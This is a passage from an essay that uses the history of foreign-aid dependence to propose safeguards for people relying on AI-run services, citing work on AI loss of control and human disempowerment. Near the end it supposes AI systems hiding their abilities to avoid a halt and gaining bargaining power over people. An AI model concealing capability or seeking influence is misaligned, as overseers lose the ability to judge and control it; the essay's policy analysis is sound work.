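The best protection for a borrowing government was money that nobody could withdraw as a punishment, such as taxes, reserves or Botswana's diamond income. The equivalent for people may be income without conditions. If the couple's public payment were 300 a month higher, they could refuse the monitors and still have 30 left even if all three bodies acted on the rating. A payment that a minister could cut at will would protect them less than shares or savings in their own names, because they would then depend on the minister instead of the three bodies.

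Having several independent providers would also help. Mkandawire (2010) notes that African governments had less choice once they could no longer play donors off against one another or borrow privately. Judging by the hiring data, a choice among companies helps little if they all buy the same screening service. A regulator would therefore have to check how many companies there are and which models and data they use.

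More providers can also mean more work. Kanbur wanted donors to pool their money behind a single plan written by the government, so that officials would stop managing hundreds of projects. Critics could answer that a government has less room to bargain with pooled donors. For people, common forms and portable records might give most of the benefit of pooling while each provider still decided separately. The records would have to exclude other providers' judgments of a person, or bad ratings would spread faster.

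Keeping their own expertise helped Botswana and Ethiopia argue with donors. Kanbur proposed that donors set standards for a government's accounts and help local staff meet them. If progress was too slow, donors could reduce their money, but they should never do the accounts themselves. A benefits agency could follow the same rule by having its staff decide a random sample of cases without AI, even if this took longer. It would keep people who could do the work and get a regular check on the AI's decisions.

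Ending dependence takes preparation. In May 1964 the United States announced that it would end its aid to Taiwan after June 1965. According to a study that Kanbur cites, Taiwan's government used the year to promote exports, loosen controls on trade and payments, and welcome more Japanese investment. The economy had already been developing for years, so the warning alone doesn't explain Taiwan's success. Still, in 2025 health ministries lost American money within weeks, and the contrast suggests that people need notice and a working alternative before an AI-run service ends or they leave it.

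Published proposals overlap with these safeguards but differ in emphasis. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that governments treat some AI systems as centres of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and set up checks and balances among the four. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human disempowerment, preventing AI from gaining too much influence and strengthening human influence.

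Mohseni recommends more specifically that people track how much of the labour, chips and electricity AI needs still depends on them, and that they keep the ability to make AI worse off if bargaining fails. Mohseni also argues that people should commit AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because terms agreed later would reflect AI's greater bargaining power. A decision to halt should not depend only on how capable an AI is, since that would give every capable AI a reason to hide its ability.

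The timing argument fits the history well. Botswana set its rules for donors early, while governments that tried to do so after the debt crisis began had little to bargain with. The history also shows that a right to refuse is worth little to someone who cannot pay next month's bills, which is easy to miss when proposing institutions. But aid offers no precedent for designing the stronger party to care about the weaker one. If AI becomes as independent as Mohseni fears, the four safeguards would probably not be enough unless AI is also designed to care about people.
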